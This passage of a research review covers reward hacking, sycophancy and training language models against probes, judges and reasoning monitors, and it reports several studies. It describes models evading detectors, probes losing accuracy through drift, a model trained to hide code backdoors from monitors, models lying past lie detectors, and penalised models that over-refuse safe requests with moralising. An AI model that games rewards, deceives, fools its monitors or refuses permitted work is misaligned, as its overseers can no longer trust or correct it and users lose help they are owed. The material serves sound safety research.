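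A proxy's robustness also depends on the kind of label it learns from. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only an expert model's numerical scores broke down within 200 training steps. Updating it on new outputs realigned it, but the policy soon over-optimised the updated version as well. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

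Which methods exploit a proxy's errors depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes this exactly for a toy model with five possible outputs and a true reward of 0.31 at the start. When the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, training raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Choosing among samples raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. Changing the prompt, which can shift the probabilities only by a limited amount, ends at 0.60. But when the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the prompt change is enough to lower the true reward to 0.04. A weak correction is therefore safe only if the model rarely produces the outputs that the proxy gets wrong.

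*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training and finds that some are harmless and a few help. Accuracy measures that weight each error by its harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did.

### Rewarding supportiveness and getting agreement

A score can diverge from its aim because of how the grading instructions are worded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models against judges that emphasised or suppressed certain values. Claude Opus wrote the grading instructions from the name of each value, and the request did not mention sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" still favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong," so the judge rewarded agreement with users.

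Models trained on emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge and 36.9% for those trained on suppressed values. The gap between emphasised and suppressed values was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points. The final grader used different instructions from the training judges and was told which claims were valid, so the increase is not just a repeat of the training score.

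The effect is small, and a developer can guard against it with little effort. For each criterion, the developer checks whether a response could satisfy it by agreeing with a false claim. The developer then has the judge score two responses to the same false claim, one that agrees and one that corrects it. If the agreeing response scores higher, the criterion needs rewriting before training starts.

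### A reward for surprising answers

In the usual example of overcorrection, a model stops giving in to users by never changing its mind, which a two-sided score would detect. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. To reduce sycophancy without knowing the correct answers, they used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. The rule rewards an answer for being more common than the respondents predicted.

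The respondents here are 64 responses from one model to the same true/false question, after a user has stated an opinion. Each response *i* gives an answer *k* and a prediction *yᵢ* of how many people would answer "true", and earns

$$r_i=\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}-\mathrm{KL}(\bar x\,\|\,y_i).$$

In the first term, x̄ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer *k*, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of the predicted shares. The second term rewards accurate predictions.

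Suppose that 75% of the responses agree with the user, but every response predicted that 85% would. Leaving out a prediction term that is the same for all responses, the reward is log(0.75/0.85), or about −0.13, for agreeing and log(0.25/0.15), or about +0.51, for disagreeing, so training favours disagreement. If every response had predicted 65%, the reward would be about +0.14 for agreeing and −0.34 for disagreeing, so predictions that are too low can temporarily reward sycophancy. In four of five runs with this kind of reward, sycophancy rose briefly before it fell.

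On a test of only 100 questions, the share of answers that SmolLM3-3B changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by two points. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers cut the share of changed answers to 1% using about one eightieth of the computation, so the first method makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce. The first method also barely changed how often Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size switched answers under an ordinary prompt.

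Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the gain comes from giving rarer answers a larger reward. Of the four related scoring rules they tried, only the two that did this reduced sycophancy. They do not claim to have shown this, because the unsuccessful rules were also noisier. One of their results also counts against the conjecture. A reward for accurate predictions alone, which ignores the answer, reduced sycophancy by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward.

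The overcorrection occurred when the reward lacked the prediction term. Under the prompt used in training, the model changed its answers 24 points less often, the largest reduction among the six rewards compared. But accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points, because the model had settled on one answer for every question. Such a model never changes its answer for a user, so its sycophancy score is perfect. Under the ordinary prompt, the same model changed its answers 24 points more often than before training.

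Nothing in the reward pulls the model back from this state, because when all 64 responses give the same answer, they all earn the same first term and GRPO has no difference to learn from. The rule for choosing which version of the model to keep made the problem worse, because it selected for the lowest sycophancy score and so favoured a collapsed version. A Phi-3 model collapsed in the same way under the full reward, and the researchers picked an earlier version by hand, using correct answers that were not used in the reward. Accuracy near 50% on a balanced set of questions had revealed the collapse. For developers without correct answers, Mytsyk and colleagues suggest checking how varied the model's answers are across many questions.

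## When training against a detector makes it less reliable

Most calculations so far use a fixed catch rate and false alarm rate for the detector. Training against the detector can change both, because a penalty favours any change that lowers the behaviour score *d*, whether or not the behaviour becomes rarer. *Detector evasion* is a learned change that lowers the score while the behaviour remains.

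In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied when training against a detector makes it less reliable and how to prevent this. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments and ran each method ten times, with the runs differing mainly in the order of the training data. The coding environment is a later version of the same researchers' December 2025 benchmark, described earlier.

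| Environment | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | accepting the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | scores for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counted twice | inventing facts |

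In the medical chat task, each question ends with the patient's suggested answer, which is wrong half the time. The right answer always earns more than a wrong one that agrees with the patient, but the model still became sycophantic. When it cannot find the right answer, agreeing with the patient still earns half the reward.

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues first tried simple penalties as large as the reward for a correct solution, with one of two detectors. One was a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a judge model, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but not this loophole. Most runs still ended in hacking. The resulting models solved slightly more problems than the untrained model when the detector was the judge, and slightly fewer when it was the probe.

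### Random errors and exploitable errors

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can evade a probe. In *semantic evasion*, the model learns to write responses that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In *representation evasion*, the model's activations change so that the same text gets a lower score than before. They measure representation evasion by scoring a response with both the trained model's activations and the original model's. The difference is the *representation drift*, which is negative when training has lowered the score of unchanged text. In the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and drift followed once hacking was already common.

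To find out how much this matters, they also built detectors that no model can evade by randomly flipping some of the true labels, which leaves no pattern in the errors for training to exploit. Such a detector with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the probe and the judge, even though these had scored 76% and 86% on a validation set.

The average rewards below show why this is surprising. The first row is Wong and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. The other rows repeat the calculation with the real detectors' error rates before training.

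| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest attempts flagged | Average for a cheat | Average for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

On these figures, the judge should have worked much better than the 70% simulated detector, because it leaves almost no advantage to cheating. But the simulated detector catches 70% of cheats throughout training, while the judge's catch rate can fall. If it fell to 30%, cheating would earn 2.6.

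Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a judge. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate before training (85.7% and 85.2%), but the models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

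Models that learned to evade one judge also evaded others. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. A second judge model is therefore not automatically an independent check. A similar problem affects chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a judge that reads this reasoning was very effective at spotting reward hacking. But penalising what such a judge flags can leave the hacking in place and make the reasoning less informative.

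### A detector can fail even when the behaviour stops

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on responses from three coding runs that had ended in hacking. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty based on this probe, the model did not hack and its activations did not drift. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the penalty again suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drift was about the same with the general deception probe (−0.24), which had failed to stop the hacking.

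Such drift weakened the deception probe in one run. The researchers had set a low threshold, so the probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them wrongly. The penalty pushed the model to lower its probe scores, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. No hacking appeared at any point, so the probe seemed to have become more accurate. But when the researchers tested it on stored examples of hacking, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before the run. A developer who planned to keep the probe as an alarm after training would have had a much weaker one, with no visible sign of the change in the model's output.

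### The balance between suppression and evasion

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from hacking. But the more it dominates the reward, the more training favours lowering *d* by any means. Wong and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call *monitor reward dominance*,

$$D=\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{first 20 steps}}\ \frac{|r_{\text{detector}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}|+|r_{\text{correct}}|},$$

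which they calculate before hacking appears. The model solves about 20% of the coding problems at that stage, so if all its code compiles, the other rewards average 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. A penalty of 3 on 10% of responses averages 0.3, which gives a ratio of about 0.27. If the detector flags 60% of responses, the ratio is about 1.6, and the detector has more influence on the reward than the task does.

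Wong and colleagues varied the ratio by changing the penalty's weight, the detector's threshold and the way the score entered the reward. Higher ratios were associated with fewer hacking runs (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, they were also associated with more drift, though this correlation was much weaker (−0.24). Small or rare penalties did not reduce hacking at all, because hacking still increased the reward even when the model did not evade the detector. At the other extreme, when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the model stopped solving problems in 40% of runs and produced useless answers with low probe scores. They count this collapse as a form of hacking.

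Screening, which drops flagged responses from the training data instead of penalising them, prevented drift completely when the detector was a probe. It did not prevent semantic evasion, and it did not help when the detector was a judge. Even with exact labels, four of ten screening runs ended in hacking, because attempts that did not meet the strict definition of a hack stayed in the training data, as in the December benchmark.

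Easier problems reduced hacking with and without a detector. All unprotected runs hacked on the standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average, and doubling the length of training did not bring the rate back up. The researchers suggest that more honest successes weaken the incentive to cheat, and the GRPO formula supports this. If a cheat is the only success among 16 responses, its advantage is 3.87. If seven honest solutions also succeed, its advantage is 1.0, so the same cheat gets about a quarter of the reinforcement.

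### Improved designs for medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these findings to the other two environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used more capable judges and, for probes, switched from penalties to screening. The changes below are percentage-point differences from training without a detector.

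| Environment and detector | Hacking with a simple penalty | Hacking with the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the reward for agreeing. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not lower it. The probe was a poor detector by ordinary standards. At its original threshold, it detected 18% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At the new threshold, it detected 75% and wrongly flagged 48%. That many false alarms would do more harm if the probe were used as a penalty than if it were used for screening.

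The biography results are less encouraging than the last row suggests. A response there counts as a hack only if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail score is above 0.70, so the separate correctness and detail scores are more informative.

| Biographies | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
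| Trained with the loophole, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The biographies were as inaccurate with the probe as without any detector, and the small drop in hacking came from their being slightly less detailed. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. In this environment, screening and easier prompts made the probe's results slightly worse. The judge stopped the extreme cases, but correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the model whose reward never overvalued detail.

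The three environments have known loopholes and exact labels, which most real training lacks. Wong and colleagues also used some examples of the hacks to set the thresholds, and a developer who has not yet seen the behaviour would have none. They tested only one small model, and they expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and may be harder to train probes for. They conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance (the judge in medical chat came closest), and that detectors do not replace careful design of the task and its reward.

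### Scores with gradients, without gradients and from a frozen model

Wong and colleagues subtracted the probe's score from the reward as a plain number. A developer can also let training adjust the activations that the probe reads, and Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches. If the model's weights are θ and the probe gives response *y* the score d_θ(y), the gradient of the average score has two parts:

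$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[d_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\left[d_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta d_\theta(y)\right].$$

The first part makes high-scoring responses less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same response scores lower. An *attached* score uses both parts, so if a harmful answer scores 3 and the probe's threshold is 2, training can lower its score below 2 without changing the answer.

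A *detached* score uses only the first part, so an update can reduce the score only by making the answer less likely. The activations can still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce the text and the activations. Drift could therefore arise in Wong and colleagues' runs even though their penalty was detached.

A *frozen* score comes from a separate model whose weights never change, such as a copy of the policy from before training. This model processes the policy's text, so the harmful answer still scores 3 if the policy's activations change. But the policy can learn to write text that the frozen model scores incorrectly.

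In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a "frozen" probe stays fixed while the model it reads keeps changing. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell until the probe flagged no harmful answers. The two kinds of answer remained distinguishable, so a new probe could have separated them again.

### Reward hacking on Countdown

Fel and colleagues tested all three kinds of score with Qwen3.5-9B on a different version of Countdown, the number puzzle that *Countdown-Code* also uses. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target number, and the target itself is in a file that the model is not allowed to read. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so a model that learns this pattern can succeed without opening the file.

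They scored each response by its most suspicious token, standardised the scores within each group of 32 responses and subtracted them from the reward with a weight of 0.4. The weight shrinks when the rewards within a group are similar, and it is zero when they are identical. This avoids the problem described earlier, where GRPO turns tiny differences in a judge's scores into full-sized advantages.

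Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Penalties based on any of the three kinds of score nearly eliminated the behaviour within about ten updates, and the models ended up solving 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Dropping the offending responses from training worked in only one of three runs.

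The change carried over without further training to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the solution. The original model opened that file in 30% of attempts, the one trained without a penalty in 99%, and the penalised ones in at most 0.4%. Models penalised with a frozen score also solved the most puzzles honestly, 71% compared with 48% to 60% for the others. The frozen scorer in this experiment was a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so the advantage may come partly from its size.

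Fel and colleagues ran stored responses from the original model through the trained models to see what a probe could still detect. The original probe's balanced accuracy was 0.98 before training, where 0.5 is chance. After 150 updates, it had fallen to 0.57 with the attached score and to between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other two. Probes refitted to the new activations reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all three cases. Training with the attached score had therefore made the original probe almost useless without removing the information it had relied on.

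### Sycophancy and harmful answers

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised reliance on sycophancy instead of its expression. OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, although a judge model labelled fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic. Sycophancy probably increases because the preferred replies come from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, a difference too subtle to see in single replies. Filtering the data, penalising individual examples and inoculation prompting all did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and useful learning.

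The reliance penalty measures how much the model's preference for one reply over another depends on a sycophancy direction. The model trained with it improved as usual on six benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed near the level from before this stage. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 means guessing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe separated the test replies perfectly. This experiment fits the problem from April 2025 better than Countdown does, because the sycophancy came from the training data as a whole and no filter could find it in individual examples.

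In a third experiment, Fel and colleagues trained two models to stop answering harmful requests, using the behaviour score as the entire reward. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its usual refusals. The table lists Mistral's results first and Llama's second.

| Training | Harmfulness, 0 to 1 | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
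| None | 0.70 / 0.71 | 98% / 98% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Attached score | 0.16 / 0.19 | 98% / 90% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Score from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.01 | 80% / 86% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The methods also differ in the direction they use, so the table alone does not show that the gradients damaged the probe. Fel and colleagues showed this with a more direct test, in which they added an attached score to training that otherwise used only the frozen copy. The original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each result comes from a single run.

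The frozen copy kept the original probe reliable through runs of 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But by the end, Mistral answered only 40% of safe requests and Llama only 58%, and they responded to harmful ones with long moralising or strings of repeated refusals. This is the substitution described in the previous section, and a probe for harmfulness cannot detect it because the answers are harmless.

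### Why the two sets of results differ

Wong and colleagues found hacking in most runs with simple penalties, whereas Fel and colleagues eliminated it on Countdown with every kind of score. The most likely reason is that honest attempts earned much more reward on Countdown. By the formula for removing the incentive to cheat, the necessary penalty shrinks towards zero as honest attempts approach certain success, and the pattern in Countdown's targets made near-certain success possible. Qwen3-4B initially solved only about a fifth of the coding problems and had no such shortcut. Wong and colleagues' own results with easier problems also support this explanation.

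The probes also differed in their training data. On Countdown, one probe was trained on the forbidden action itself, while the deception probe in the coding environment was trained on other tasks and caught only half of the cheats. Wong and colleagues also suppressed hacking with a probe trained on the actual hack. But a specialised probe can't be the whole explanation, because Fel and colleagues also succeeded with a direction taken from cheating in general software tasks.

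The strengths of the penalties are harder to compare. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), which uses an attached probe alongside penalties that rely only on scores, points out that equal penalty weights do not mean equal pressure, because the scores have different units and affect the model's parameters by different routes. The weight of 0.4 on Countdown therefore can't be compared directly with the weights in the coding environment.

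The two papers' probe results are closer than they first appear, because in both the original probe lost some accuracy even without gradients through its score. Fel and colleagues call theirs largely reliable because the loss was about ten points over three runs. In Wong and colleagues' run without hacking, the share of hacks caught fell further, from 89% to 48%, but this was a single run with an unusually sensitive threshold. They measured drift with the old probe, so a refitted one might still work. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that a probe used to reward fewer hallucinations still worked as a monitor afterwards. Wong and colleagues note that many such experiments run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which protects it from drift in the policy.

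Refitting takes little compute if the developer has kept labelled examples, because the new model only has to process the old text. But a probe that recognises the original model's hacks may miss new kinds that appeared during training, as the biography probe did. Refitting during training may also push information into a form that the probe cannot read. Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed whatever a linear probe could read from a small artificial network, and eventually the network went on using the information in a form that only a nonlinear probe could detect. They found little sign of this in the language models they trained to avoid harmful answers, but they leave open whether their favourable results will hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

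## Checking the result with measures kept out of training

A developer who has trained on a detector cannot use the same detector to show that the behaviour has gone. This requires a different measure, so the developer must decide which detectors to train on and which to hold back. Researchers disagree about how to divide them.

### Which detectors developers may train on

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. The falling catch rates in the previous section are the kind of result he predicted.

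Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule allows developers to train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on any technique for analysing that. Developers use those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on them destroys that ability. He was responding to OpenAI's finding that penalising suspicious reasoning can hide reward hacking without stopping it. The rule permits the sycophancy penalty used for GPT-5, which scored responses, and forbids any penalty based on a probe.

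The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay reviewing the debate about chain of thought (CoT), reports that he regards RLHF as a uniquely bad method because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good to the rater, so nobody notices the fault or can fix it. GPT-4o is only partial evidence for his view. User approval did reward flattery, but the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. Wentworth would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write a goal directly into it. Nobody can do this yet, and the essay expresses doubt that anyone will.

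Mowshowitz's boundary between output and reasoning is also hard to maintain. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning can become less revealing even when the monitor used in training sees only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

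Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study by Wong and colleagues, defends research on using model internals in training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training pushes a model towards some proxy for what the developer wants, so he sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Some aims may be much easier to specify with activations, such as getting the model to act for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching.

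Nanda also questions how robust a detector has to be. Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward, so the detector must withstand strong pressure if fooling it is the only way to get a high reward. A weaker detector is enough when honest work earns nearly as much reward. This fits the contrast in the previous section between Countdown and the harder LeetCode problems.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, replied that the ban preserves a final check. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still check the activations. After training on activations, the worry is that the model has learned to disguise those too, leaving nothing else to check. Nanda answered that activations can be examined with many tools, so a nonlinear probe may still work after a linear one has failed. He also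 wrote that he does not trust any existing lie detector, which means the ban protects a method of checking whose value nobody has yet established.

### What the experiments support

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the experiments that favour training on detectors. In one, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden backdoors into code while evading monitors. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When Anthropic trained it against both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to improve its success without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

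The research organisation FAR used lie detectors to label training data for models whose raters preferred undetected lies. With reinforcement learning and a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, when the KL penalty was strong, or when they were trained on fixed preference pairs. That is a large improvement, but few developers would accept a model that lied in a fifth of such cases. The result also depends on how many of the lies the model has yet to invent the detector would catch, which nobody can measure in advance.

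*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, adds an explanation of why the KL penalty worked. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of work on training with activations, they trained four models on coding tasks where the models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. An honest starting model is unlikely to produce either the cheats or the convoluted excuses that accompany them, so a KL penalty discourages both. With large enough KL and detector penalties, models stayed honest and passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat. A KL penalty would do little about sycophancy that the starting model already has.

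*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that combining a test program, a reward model and a monitor of reasoning creates a new reward function, which is still imperfect. Combining them helps only if some detectors catch the behaviours that fool others, and the judges that Wong and colleagues tested tended to fail together.

The positions therefore differ mainly in which measures they expect to remain trustworthy.

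| Position | Judges of final answers | Monitors of written reasoning | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | do not train on them | do not train on them | do not train on them |
| Mowshowitz | train on them | do not train on them | do not train on them |
| *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* | possible | harder to justify than probes | possible if unrelated measures remain |
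| *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* | train on them | some, with caution | some, with caution |

The case for treating reasoning differently from activations is strong. If training moves a model's scheming out of its written reasoning, no monitor of that reasoning can find it, whereas a developer can fit a new probe for activations at another layer or on other data. People can also read reasoning directly. Whether rewards conflict matters too. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose work *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses, found that rewards for the reasoning made it less informative when they conflicted with rewards for the output. A penalty for planning to cheat conflicts with a reward that cheating can earn, while a reward for clear writing probably doesn't conflict with rewards for the output.

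OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, reports that the judge used in reinforcement learning did not see the reasoning. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic has described the same policy but accidentally trained on reasoning several times. A developer who uses reasoning as a held-out measure therefore has to verify that no grader saw it.

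### Why validation differs from training

Using a detector to reject finished models may seem to be just a gentler way of training on it. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this intuition is wrong. Suppose that half of all training runs produce good models, that each run is independent, and that a detector catches 90% of bad models and never flags good ones. Of 100 runs, 50 are good and pass. Of the 50 bad ones, 5 pass. The chance that a passing model is good is

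$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{50}{55}\approx 0.91.$$

The developer can discard any number of failed runs without changing this figure, because a failure has no effect on the next run. On average, the developer needs 1.8 runs to get one that passes.

Suppose the developer adds the detector to the reward, and every bad model that would have failed can pass after a small change but is still bad. All 100 models then pass and only 50 are good, so the probability that a passing model is good is back to 0.5 and the test has added no information. MacDermott uses a less favourable example, in which 10% of models are good and the test classifies 90% of both good and bad models correctly. Using the test for validation raises the share of good models among those that pass to 50%, while training on an easily fooled test leaves it at 10%.

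He compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice finds one by asking strangers to translate a sentence and paying the first who can. Bob puts the same sentence on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the person speaks French.

MacDermott concludes that training on a misalignment detector is doomed. That is stronger than his example supports, because it assumes that training changes only which bad models pass. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to him, points out that training may also produce more good models. In terms of odds,

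$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

In the worked case, validation gives odds of 10 × 1 = 10. If training on the detector lowers the first factor from 10 to 4, training still gives better odds than validation when more than 71% of the resulting models are good. If the detector becomes useless, more than 91% have to be good. Fel and colleagues' results on Countdown suggest that some tasks reach these levels, but a developer needs another measure to know whether a particular task does.

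### When failed runs matter

Training runs are rarely independent. Two runs that differ only in random seed share the same data, reward and design mistakes. Suppose the developer's method is equally likely to be sound, in which case 90% of the models it produces are good, or unsound, in which case 10% are. The overall share of good models is still half, and the detector is the same as before, but each failure is now evidence that the method is unsound.

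| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the method is sound, before the passing run | Chance that the passing model is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 2 | 1% | 55% |

With more failures, the last figure approaches 53%. A developer who reruns the same method until a model passes should therefore report how many models failed. Rerunning a weak method only selects among its results. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using a good detector on disposable runs to find out which methods to abandon.

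A validation test also becomes less reliable when developers use its scores to choose their next attempt. MacDermott says they usually do this and so can overfit to the test, though he considers this much less of a problem than overfitting to the reward. As with the choice among system-prompt wordings, the developer should test the chosen model again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### An acceptance procedure

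A developer can put these points into practice as follows:

1. Before training, fix the held-out prompts, the scoring method, the pass mark and a set of labelled examples of the behaviour.
2. Train with several seeds and several penalty weights.
3. Measure the behaviour, the task, the opposite fault and related properties.
4. Read samples of the responses, including ones that no detector flagged.
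5. Release the model to a small group and compare its live results with the offline ones.
6. State in advance which results would lead to withdrawal, and keep an approved version ready.

#### Choosing and checking the held-out measure

The held-out measure should examine something different from what the detector examines, because a second judge model with similar instructions may share the first one's mistakes. If a judge supplied the sycophancy penalty, the held-out measure could use the paired prompts described earlier, with and without the user's opinion, which a program can score.

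The labelled examples test the measure itself, which may deteriorate even if nobody trains on it. In another environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models learned to write the expected results into their code, and the AUROC of general deception probes at detecting this fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found such drift even without a probe penalty. A new probe trained specifically on this kind of cheating still separated it perfectly from honest work. Before trusting a low reading, the developer should run the labelled examples through the new model and check that the probe still detects them.

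#### How many runs and how many responses

Different seeds can lead to opposite results, as in the screening experiments. If a method fails in 30% of runs, three runs will all succeed 34% of the time, but ten will all succeed only 3% of the time. If ten runs of a large model are too expensive, the developer can run the seeds on a smaller model and treat the result as weaker evidence about the large one. Trying several values of the weight λ also shows whether the chosen value is in a wide safe range or close to one at which the model collapses.

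A test with no failures does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. No cases in 300 trials puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A service that gives a million comparable answers a day could still produce nearly 10,000 bad ones. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a case.

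The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the detector misses nothing. If the 300 responses are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the model behaves the same way in all ten answers to a prompt, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10%. If the detector catches half of all cases, the limit for 300 independent trials doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so results from a thousand trivia questions are little evidence of how the model treats someone who describes a delusion.

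#### Checking what else changed

The developer should set a separate pass mark for each thing that must not get worse. For sycophancy, these include accuracy, warmth, and the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when it sees good evidence. A single average could hide losses on one measure behind gains on another. The developer should also check related properties, because earlier side effects, such as the change in refusals after steering against hallucination, were hard to guess.

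Reading responses can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, such as the goblins. If 2% of responses have some odd feature, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. A reader may not recognise a single case as part of a pattern, so it helps to compare the sample with the previous model's responses to the same prompts. The developer should also read the responses with the best behaviour scores, since a model that exploits the detector will produce many high-scoring responses.

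#### Live use and withdrawal

Offline tests use prompts that the developer thought of, which may differ from the ones users write. GPT-5's sycophancy fell by broadly similar proportions in offline and early live tests, which makes it less likely that the gain was confined to the test prompts. If the live improvement had been much smaller, OpenAI would have had reason to collect the prompts where the model failed and revise the offline test.

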